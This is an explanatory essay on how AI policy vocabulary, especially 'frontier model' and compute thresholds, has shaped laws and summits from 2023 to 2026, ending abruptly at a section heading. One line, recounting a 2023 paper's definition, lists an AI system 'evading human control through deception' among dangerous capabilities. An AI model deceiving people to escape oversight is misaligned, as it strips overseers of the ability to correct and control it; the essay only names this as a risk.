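# How the vocabulary of AI safety shapes which risks and policies seem reasonable

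## How a word could change a policy

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. People who write laws, government plans and company policies in this field share a small vocabulary, with terms such as "frontier model," "compute threshold," "race," "pause" and "alignment tax."

In autumn 2026, people in Washington argued over the first of these terms, "frontier". Politico had published a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was circulating in Congress. The draft classed a model as "frontier" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, responded with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", quoted in part in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches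 Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He was still making this argument at the end of November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, leading models take roughly 10²⁷ operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

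A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is a frontier model under the Anthropic draft but not under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, though its dangers are the same either way. Those states set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains.

The wording of a statutory definition can clearly change a policy, because it determines what the law covers. It is much less clear whether vocabulary affects policy in other ways. Calling AI development a "race", or a halt to it a "pause", might change what the public will support, what legislators spend their time on and what researchers study. But the people who use those words may have already settled on their policies for other reasons.

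The five terms have these meanings throughout:

- A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, a "moving label", as Rijo (2026) puts it in *Explaining frontier model*, that some laws pin to training compute.
- A compute threshold is an amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP) above which legal duties apply.
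- A race is AI development described as a contest that one country or company will win.
- A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing more powerful AI systems, while a moratorium is a formal, time-limited ban, either on AI development or on laws about AI.
- An alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model behave as intended.

### Framing

Social scientists would call most of this framing, which means presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out and others recede. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) distinguishes two types. Equivalence framing changes the words but not the content. For example, a law that covers 5 of every 100 AI developers can also be described as exempting 95. Emphasis framing changes which facts, risks or values a message stresses. One speaker might present the same law as protection against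 bioweapons, and another as a burden on startups.

The kind of frame limits what an experiment can show. If two groups read logically identical descriptions of a law and give different answers, the wording is responsible, since neither group learned a fact that the other lacked. But if an emphasis frame, such as a message about bioweapons, raises support, some readers may have heard a relevant consideration for the first time, and it is reasonable to change one's mind because of that. Some scholars want the field to abandon emphasis frames, arguing that their effects are hard to tell apart from those of agenda-setting, the process by which some issues get policymakers' attention and others do not. Brugman sees good reasons to keep studying both kinds of frame. Politicians rarely confine themselves to logically equivalent statements, so experiments limited to them are a poor guide to real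 debate. Researchers have mostly chosen the more realistic emphasis frames, which made up about nine in ten of the frames in political experiments that Brugman and Burgers reviewed.

The types are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. A speaker's choice between two equivalent descriptions can reveal their opinion, because someone who reports that two thirds of voters support a policy is probably in favour of it. This is common with AI vocabulary. A listener who hears an official propose a "pause" rather than a "ban" will draw conclusions about the official's intentions, even if the two proposals would have identical terms. So when changing a word changes people's answers, they may be responding to what they think the speaker wants.

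### Four routes from a word to a policy

A word can change a policy most directly through a legal definition. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review covering 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, Maas (2023) points out that a statutory definition sets the scope of a law and of an agency's power to enforce it. Courts in many countries also read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so they could give a phrase like "frontier AI" a scope that specialists never intended.

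His main worry is what he calls governance misspecification, in which lawmakers choose a term as a proxy for what concerns them and the term then stops matching that concern. US export controls in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still did little to keep computing power from US adversaries. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a bombardment system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

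Evidence for this route is fairly easy to collect. A researcher can find a law in which only a definition changed, or apply two definitions to the same list of models, and compare which developers each definition covers.

A label could also affect policy by changing public opinion, if officials then respond to it. The natural test is a survey experiment, which randomly assigns people to different texts or wordings and compares their answers. A difference between the groups shows only that the wording changed answers in the survey. To affect policy, the change must also be large and lasting enough to survive competing messages outside the survey, and officials must act on it. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) titled their meta-analysis of framing effects in politics *Real, but Limited*, a fair caution that a measurable effect may not be politically important. An ordinary poll taken after a term has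 caught on is weaker evidence, because whatever made the term popular may also have changed opinion.

A third possibility is that a word changes what legislators pay attention to. Committees have limited time, and a chair who thinks of AI as a race with China may schedule hearings on chips and electricity, while one who thinks of catastrophic accidents may call in model evaluators. The best evidence would come from experiments in which legislators or their staff receive messages that differ only in the frame. The next best would be a record of hearings and bills changing subject after a frame arrives, in legislatures that adopted it but not in similar ones that didn't. Maas cites weaker but suggestive evidence from Krafft and colleagues, who found that policymakers tend to define AI by human-like performance, while AI researchers more often define it by technical function. Krafft and colleagues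 suggest that this might prime policymaking towards future threats, but the difference in vocabulary could also have arisen because policymakers were already worried about different things.

The name of a field may affect which research gets funded. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to using "safety" only for risks of human extinction, because this implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety issue for the people it affects. A funder who accepted the narrow usage would presumably reject studies of bias under a safety programme. Showing that this happens would require evidence that budgets or people moved between problems after a change of name. Counting papers that contain the new term isn't enough, because researchers can easily relabel work they meant to do anyway, for example by adding "alignment" to the title of an old project.

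### Do terms steer policy, or follow it?

The argument that vocabulary steers policy starts from the claim that no description of AI is neutral. Any definition treats some feature of the technology as the one that matters, and Maas argues that this brings in analogies that shape the response, even when people try to avoid them. He cites work by Murdick and others showing that the definition of "AI research" affects which metrics analysts use to compare countries, and so which country looks "ahead". Someone who reads such a ranking and concludes that a country must catch up is relying on that definition without noticing it.

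Maas's discussion of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a human can), shows how a word could narrow the policy options. Talk of AGI may suggest that such systems are inevitable, and so shift debate from whether anyone should build them to how society should cope when they arrive. If officials associate the term with science fiction, it may delay action instead. Maas also sees a benefit in the term, because the leading companies say AGI is their goal and the public can hardly judge that goal without a word for it.

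Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, treat "AI" as a mobilising concept, an idea they borrow from the historian Reinhart Koselleck. A mobilising concept is a term that describes a future and also helps to bring it about. Their evidence is a close reading of 31 English-language texts, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022: 13 by enthusiasts, 10 by people they call catastrophists, 5 by critics of both, and 3 that present several views.

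They group their findings under four themes, and they think the language in each makes some responses harder to consider. Many of the texts compare human and machine intelligence and speak of "humanity" as though everyone had the same stake, which makes it harder for the groups that suffer most from AI to organise around their own grievances. Others describe AI as an agent slipping out of control. The 2023 open letter that called for a pause, for instance, used the phrase "an out-of-control race". This language leaves people to react to a technology that other people are choosing to build. On economics, enthusiasts present free competition as the natural order, while catastrophists want regulation mainly for existential threats (risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects) and pass over questions such as who loses work. The last theme is time. Describing change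 as sudden and unprecedented makes immediate action seem the right response and leaves little room for democratic deliberation.

This is a careful account of what the language implies to a reader who accepts it. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues did not measure what any reader did next, and they chose their texts partly for prominence, so the claim that the language changes what readers do remains an inference. Part of their argument is also out of date. They held that talk of acceleration overstated the speed of progress, partly because GPT-4 did poorly on programming problems it had not seen before. Models have since improved so much on such problems that some of the acceleration talk from 2023 now looks like a reasonable forecast.

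The rival view holds that interests and events drive policy, and that people then choose words to suit them. If so, the same words should turn up in support of opposed policies, as "slow down" has. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reported in September that Anthropic's chief executive wanted third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. A day later, Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) that Sacks, the former czar, also wanted the companies to slow down, but thought product liability should discipline them and opposed an approval regime.

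The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill is more ambiguous. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the bill read like business interests winning out over safety concerns. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that after days of criticism the company told lawmakers it would rewrite the clause overriding some state AI laws, calling the clause's wording "not precise enough". Here the pressure came before the change in wording. A defender of the steering view can fairly reply that nobody spends days fighting over a clause whose wording makes no difference. That reply seems largely right for legal text, but it doesn't apply to slogans.

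Slogans can circulate well before they have any legal content. Amodei argued for slowing down in an essay on "pacing" the frontier. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying that such ideas were so new that the company was still working on "if or how they can be converted into policy language".

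The interests view has its own weakness. It can explain any position a company takes, because an observer can find some interest that the position serves. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that companies in the same line of business disagreed about a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Anyone who explains that split by interests should say in advance what each company's interest is and why those interests differ.

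Stated so that they could turn out wrong, the two views predict different things on each route:

| Route | If terms steer policy | If interests and events drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition | Lawmakers keep a definition after the technology has outgrown it, and the law's coverage drifts from what they intended | Affected companies get the definition rewritten once it starts to cost them |
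| Public opinion | People judge an identical policy differently under different names, even after hearing counter-arguments | The name matters little once people know the content, and opinion moves after incidents |
| Legislators' attention | Hearings and bills change subject after a new frame arrives, with no event to prompt them | Hearings follow incidents, elections and lobbying, and legislators pick a fitting frame afterwards |
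| Research funding | Researchers take up different problems after a funder renames a field | Researchers retitle existing work and carry on |

A company might push for a definition out of self-interest, and the definition might then bind the company and its rivals for years after that interest has changed.

### What a document can and cannot show

Much of the evidence on AI vocabulary consists of documents, but a word's appearance in a document does not establish that it influenced policy. Suppose a government plan describes AI as a race and proposes to loosen regulation. The idea of a race may have persuaded the drafters. They may have already decided to loosen regulation and thought the word "race" would win support for it. Or a rival country's new model may have prompted both the policy and the word. The plan would read the same in all three cases, so its text cannot show whether the policy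 would have been different if the drafters had used another word.

Starting from the laws that contain "frontier model" also creates a selection problem, because it leaves out the terms that drafters tried and dropped, as well as similar laws that don't use the phrase. Using the same term can also hide the lack of an agreed meaning. In July 2026 the White House was reportedly close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, yet Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed what counts as a frontier model among the questions still open. Since the term was in use before anyone had settled its scope, it cannot alone have determined which models the framework would cover.

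Documents are more useful when they come in a dated series. Successive drafts of a bill, for example, show whether a definition changed before or after a company objected to it. A term that entered the record only after a policy was settled can't have caused that policy, but a term that appeared earlier may also have had no effect on it.

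## How "frontier model" became a policy category

Writers used "frontier" for new technology long before anyone proposed to regulate AI under that name. Nerlich's *Frontier AI* (Making Science Public, 2023) cites a 1955 example from the Oxford English Dictionary, about guided missiles. In a news database, "frontier AI" began to appear around 2018, quite often in Chinese sources. In March of that year, China Daily reported that the science minister wanted more work on "key and frontier AI-related science issues". Nerlich found only nine results for "frontier AI" in a search of academic articles, the earliest from 2019. Another 2019 paper, on finance, counted expert systems as a frontier technology, although programmers had been building them for decades. In these texts, "frontier" meant something like "new and promising", and Nerlich saw no connection with existential risk.

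### A definition based on danger

On 6 July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as very capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" that put public safety at severe risk. (A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.) Its examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, enabling catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The paper proposed safety standards for such models, registration and reporting duties for their developers, and possibly licences.

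The word "could" matters because some of the duties the paper proposes begin before a developer has finished a model, so a regulator would need to know in advance which models the duties cover. But nobody had a reliable way to predict what a planned model would be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested looking first at models that advance the state of the art, and identifying them by the amount of compute used in training. Their definition was about danger, but they expected regulators to apply it by estimating capability from training compute.

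Some of the 24 authors would have preferred a definition that left out danger and covered any development aimed at new and broad capabilities. A regulator could then decide who was covered without first judging how dangerous a model might be. According to the paper's appendix on legal definitions, none of the options seemed fully satisfying.

The category also leaves out some dangerous systems. Researchers had already used a narrow drug-discovery system to generate more than 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. Anderljung and colleagues excluded such systems because they thought more targeted rules would work better for them. They avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU was already using it in its AI Act.

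### From a trade body to statutes

Twenty days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic (2023) announced that the Forum would advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers and support uses of AI such as early cancer detection. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, saw it as possibly the first real AI lobby, formed to help craft regulation. The companies defined a frontier model as a large, versatile model whose abilities "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". This definition doesn't mention danger. It is also slightly odd if taken literally, because once the most advanced model has been built, it is an existing model and no longer meets the definition.

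The British government adopted the definition based on danger. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it had renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. Its official definition of "frontier AI" closely followed a July blog post by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The government then used the term to describe the subject of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

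At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had signed voluntary commitments. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Adding "match" fixed the oddity in the Forum's wording, but the definition still did not mention danger.

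The companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating what level of risk they considered intolerable and how they would stay below it. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. Anthropic and OpenAI had published such frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit, so the commitment partly described what these three were already doing. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) lists all three among the companies that had adopted the term, and uses the Seoul definition.

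The promises apply only to frontier models, which are defined relative to other models. If a signatory falls behind its competitors, its next model may not count as frontier, even if it is more dangerous than any model that existed when the company signed. A definition based on danger would avoid this problem but would be much harder to apply.

Legislators were slower to use the word "frontier". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the main early attempts to separate the most advanced models from the rest. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered "dual-use foundation models", and the EU's AI Act has a different category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". California's SB 1047 had "Frontier" in its title, but its legal duties applied to a "covered model". The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

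In 2025, California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act also uses "frontier model" in its definitions and ties the term to the compute threshold that New York and Illinois share. New York brought its own act into line with California's language in March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation. None of these definitions depends on how capable or dangerous the model is.

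The EU and the Biden administration both created a category of this kind without calling it "frontier", so the idea that the most advanced models need their own rules evidently didn't depend on the word. If the word had an effect, it more likely influenced which models ended up in the category, or how the category sounded to outsiders.

### One model under four definitions

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The table shows how far the definitions diverge by applying each one, including the two that came later, to GPT-4 as it stood at the end of that year.

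| Definition | Date | What makes a model "frontier" | Does GPT-4 qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | July 2023 | It could have capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety | Probably not |
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | It exceeds the most advanced existing models | Not if read literally |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | It matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Yes |
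| California's SB 53 | 2025 | Its training compute exceeds a fixed amount | No |

The first answer is the least certain. Anderljung and colleagues thought that no broadly capable model so far appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. That puts GPT-4 just outside their definition, although someone who trusted the available tests less could argue that it belonged inside. The last answer is clear, because no model on the market in 2023 had crossed the threshold California later adopted. Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025.

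The models that each definition covers can also change over time. GPT-4 is long past being among the most capable models, so it would no longer meet the Seoul definition. But its training compute has not changed, and it still exceeds the lower threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A relative definition drops old models automatically, whereas a compute threshold continues to cover them until someone changes the number or, in the EU, the developer rebuts the presumption.

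In everyday policy writing, the term is looser than any of these. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, defines frontier models as the most advanced at a given time and then names seven, one each from seven companies, including Mistral and DeepSeek. That looks more like a list of prominent developers than a ranking of models by capability.

### Objections to the word

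Some critics object to the associations of the word "frontier". Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, argue that the American frontier served as a "permission structure" for taking land and exploiting people, and that talk of an AI frontier could serve the same purpose. They compare training data to the water that gold miners claimed for themselves in 1840s California, because companies have taken copyrighted material and hoped that the courts would not catch up. They also cite OpenAI's use of Kenyan workers, who were paid little more than a dollar an hour to process data that included graphic descriptions of violence and abuse. *AI has a racism and sexism problem*, a PoliticsHome opinion piece published before the Bletchley summit, also connects the metaphor with colonial expansion. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, calls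 for rejecting the term "frontier AI" altogether.

The history is real, but it is hard to tell how much the word "frontier" contributes to the conduct that Sanders and Schneier describe. Companies have an obvious financial reason to use free data and cheap labour, whatever anyone calls their models. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge the profit motive, and most of their remedies are economic, such as a public alternative to corporate AI, a higher minimum wage and caps on profits. In law, the label has mostly restricted developers rather than given them more freedom. California, for example, requires developers of frontier models to report incidents and publish risk assessments, which other developers don't have to do.

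A second complaint is that an AI company coined the term. In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who was taking part in the summit, wrote that ministers had "let the AI industry set the agenda", that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI", and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, asked for a source on the coinage. The first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, most of whose authors did not work for OpenAI. Nerlich's examples from 2018 also count against the claim.

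A weaker version of Stilgoe's charge still holds, however. Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab, four of them with OpenAI. Some of these companies put the term in the name of their trade body within three weeks. "Frontier AI Regulation" itself warned that regulators would need expertise from frontier companies and might therefore favour them, and it recommended seeking detailed input from academia and civil society first.

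The third objection is that focusing on future models takes attention away from people whom AI harms now. In his Noema magazine essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan gives the example of warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm monitors. He concedes that Biden's executive order mentioned civil rights and labour, but notes that it placed its strongest requirements on developers of very large models. He thinks the UK went further by building a taskforce around extreme and hypothetical risks.

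### The case for a narrow category

Defenders of the category see its narrowness as its main advantage. If the heaviest duties fall only on a few developers with very large budgets, a startup that builds an application on someone else's model can mostly ignore them. Anderljung and colleagues tentatively expected this to help smaller companies, because the developer of the underlying model would already have dealt with its worst risks. California goes further and reserves its strictest rules for frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

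"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" says that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems, and that frontier regulation should complement that work. The Center for Data Innovation similarly argues that discrimination and surveillance depend mainly on how someone uses a system, so they belong in laws about use, such as Colorado's on automated decisions. Lazar, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, responds to the broader criticism that thinking about future systems feeds hype. He defends such thinking as long as it stays within what people can reasonably foresee from current technology and institutions.

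This reply works only if the other laws also get passed. The division of labour does not help a warehouse worker if legislators stop after the frontier law. In the United States, Congress has so far done roughly the opposite of what O'Sullivan's argument would suggest. It passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to distribute intimate images without consent, while Sexton wrote in May 2026 that the federal government still did not regulate frontier development. This is one statute in one country, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the frontier category had used up legislators' attention.

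Later events have also weakened the claim that the risks were mostly imaginary. The July 2023 list included offensive cyber capability, and Sexton reports that by spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting access to their newest models because the models were so effective at cyberattacks. Stilgoe could still argue that the government gave too little time to other problems in 2023, even if these risks were real.

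A better criticism may be that the category is too narrow for its purpose. Sexton supports frontier rules but thinks they miss agentic systems, meaning software that lets a model operate other programs, because even an unremarkable model can be risky when combined with such software.

### What the alternatives would have implied

People who work on AI policy were discussing which terms to use while "frontier model" was becoming a policy category. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 guide for people trying to improve government policy on extreme risks, compares "frontier AI" with the main alternatives and includes comments from three practitioners.

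It recommends "frontier AI" for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns that models behind the frontier could also be dangerous and would be available to more people. Its notes on connotation report that one person associated "frontier" with American expansion and colonialism. But the word seemed to be well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, who had Kennedy's "New Frontier" and the more recent Endless Frontier Act as precedents. Because industry had settled on the term, someone who used it might also seem more sympathetic to industry.

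The guide's default term was "advanced AI", which is neutral and has little jargon. But a speaker has to explain what counts as advanced, and the term doesn't separate the leading developers from everyone else. "General-purpose AI" sounded less speculative than AGI and was familiar from the EU's legislation, but it sets a lower bar, so it covers both GPT-4 and a hypothetical AGI. "AGI" put many people off because it sounded like science fiction, and some critics regarded it as marketing. The guide also raises a worry that talking about AGI could encourage more people to try to build it.

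One of the three practitioners avoided "AGI" for a different reason: it suggests a single identifiable point at which risks turn catastrophic. This person preferred phrases like "increasingly advanced AI systems". The same objection seems to apply to "frontier model" once a statute ties it to a numerical threshold. Another practitioner treated "highly capable foundation model" as a near-synonym and had also been using "frontier model", especially since the Forum's launch.

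These writers must have believed that words affect audiences, since they took the trouble to compare terms. But they started with the systems they were worried about and the policy they wanted, and then looked for the term that would best promote that policy. Their comparison records what experienced people expected, and it doesn't measure whether any official responded differently to different terms.

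### How much the term narrowed Bletchley

The British government seems to have been interested in extreme risks before it adopted "frontier AI" as an official category. Ian Hogarth had written an op-ed warning about "God-like AI" before he led the taskforce, which was then still named after foundation models. The government announced a summit on AI safety in June 2023, a month before the paper by Anderljung and colleagues appeared. When it renamed the taskforce in September, it said the new name reflected the team's focus on frontier AI, which implies that the focus came before the name.

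The term may still have affected where officials drew the line. Foundation models already raised questions about bias, copyright and jobs, and a summit on "foundation models" could hardly have left those out. The government defined "frontier AI" to cover only models that could severely threaten public safety and global security. In October it announced that the summit would seek consensus on "the risks of Frontier AI". Stilgoe and others raised policing, workers' rights, education and the climate at a fringe event the day before the summit opened.

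Officials could have kept those subjects off the programme without the new term, since many people already understood "AI safety" just as narrowly. But "frontier AI" gave them a ready definition that made leaving those subjects out look like a matter of scope. The government did include critics among the reviewers of *Frontier AI*, its discussion paper for the summit. Arvind Narayanan, who is well known for criticising AI hype, reviewed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who are more worried about catastrophe. However, the reviewers could only comment on a paper whose subject the government had already chosen.

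On this evidence, the term probably had a modest effect on the agenda, while the choice to concentrate on severe risks had a large one. Drafts of the programme from that summer could change this judgement if they showed that broader topics disappeared only after officials adopted the definition. The summit also did not settle which systems belong in the category. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration had not yet agreed on criteria for telling high-risk systems from other AI.

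## Compute thresholds in law

Most lawmakers who needed a criterion for frontier models chose training compute. Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model is trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more.

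The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the 10²⁶ that American states use. Meta would have needed to train a model of this size on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed the American threshold, and to stop at about 4 trillion to stay under the European one.

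The formula is an approximation. If a model uses a fraction of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. The formula also leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards successful attempts. The developer has to add the compute for these stages separately.

### From a placeholder to state law

The 10²⁶ figure entered American policy as a placeholder. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, gave a long qualitative definition of a "dual-use foundation model", based on high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A company could hardly apply this definition to a model it had not yet trained. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions. Until it did, the reporting duties covered any model trained with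 "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations", as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* sets out.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the figure was 10²³, a thousand times lower, so the drafters evidently thought the risk from a given amount of compute varied by domain. Companies training models above either threshold had to report their training runs, security and safety test results to the government, whatever their revenue. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

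Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users. The Act has no revenue test for this category. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025.

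The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use compute in two more places. A model normally counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. And a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the large Llama model, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the systemic-risk threshold. Very few companies that adapt a model of that size will use nearly that much compute.

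The version of California's SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with either more than 10²⁶ operations or enough compute that a developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as such a model would have in 2024. The second test was meant to catch efficient models that fell below the first threshold. *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes an exemption that developers could claim by explaining to a new Frontier Model Division why their model was incapable of massive harm.

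After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the state assembly replaced the performance test with a cost test. To be covered, a model now had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The performance test had been an alternative to the compute threshold, so it extended the bill to capable models trained with little compute. Changing "or" to "and" exempted models that exceeded the threshold but cost less to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the cost test made no difference at first, because training on that scale already cost more than $100 million. But computing gets cheaper, so the exemption would probably have grown every year. The final bill also let a state agency reset the compute figure from 2027, but not the cost figure.

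SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols, to be able to shut a model down, and not to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations but requires far less of developers. This suggests that his main concern was the duties in SB 1047 rather than its definition of the models it covered.

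SB 53 closes one gap in how compute is counted. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning" or other material modification. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to exceed the compute threshold. All frontier developers must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

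### New York's rewrite and the texts of 2026

New York's RAISE Act, enacted in December 2025, originally had a different design. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the Act defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute, or one derived from such a model by knowledge distillation, which means training a new, usually smaller model on the outputs of an existing one. The main duties applied to "large developers", companies that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute overall.

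In March 2026 New York dropped the cost floor and the distillation clause and replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The amendments also give the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as a response to Governor Hochul's concerns.

Illinois copied California's definition and revenue test but also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the bill passed the state House unanimously, and OpenAI endorsed it.

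The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and adds two tiers based on how much a developer earns and spends. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year. A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A federally licensed verification organisation would also assess it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July.

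Two other texts from June 2026 depart from the pattern. In a policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower compute threshold of 10²⁵, but only for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. David Sacks focused on the compute threshold when he attacked Anthropic's later draft bill for covering startups. This financial test may protect startups better than a higher compute threshold would, because a startup could train a model above even 10²⁶ and stay exempt as long as its revenue and research spending remained below the limits.

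President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains no compute figure. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a mandatory licensing scheme.

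| Text | Compute line | Money test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | None | Revoked |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵, as a presumption | None | In force |
| California SB 1047 (final version, 2024) | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the strictest duties | In force |
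| New York RAISE Act (original, 2025) | 10²⁶, or distilled from such a model | Model cost above $100 million, unless distilled; separate spending test for developers | Replaced in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (amended, 2026) | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the strictest duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the strictest duties | Signed; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
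| FRONTIER Act (2026) | 10²⁶ | Two tiers of revenue and AI spending | A bill |
| Executive order of June 2026 | None; a cyber benchmark | None | In effect, voluntary |

### Why drafters chose compute

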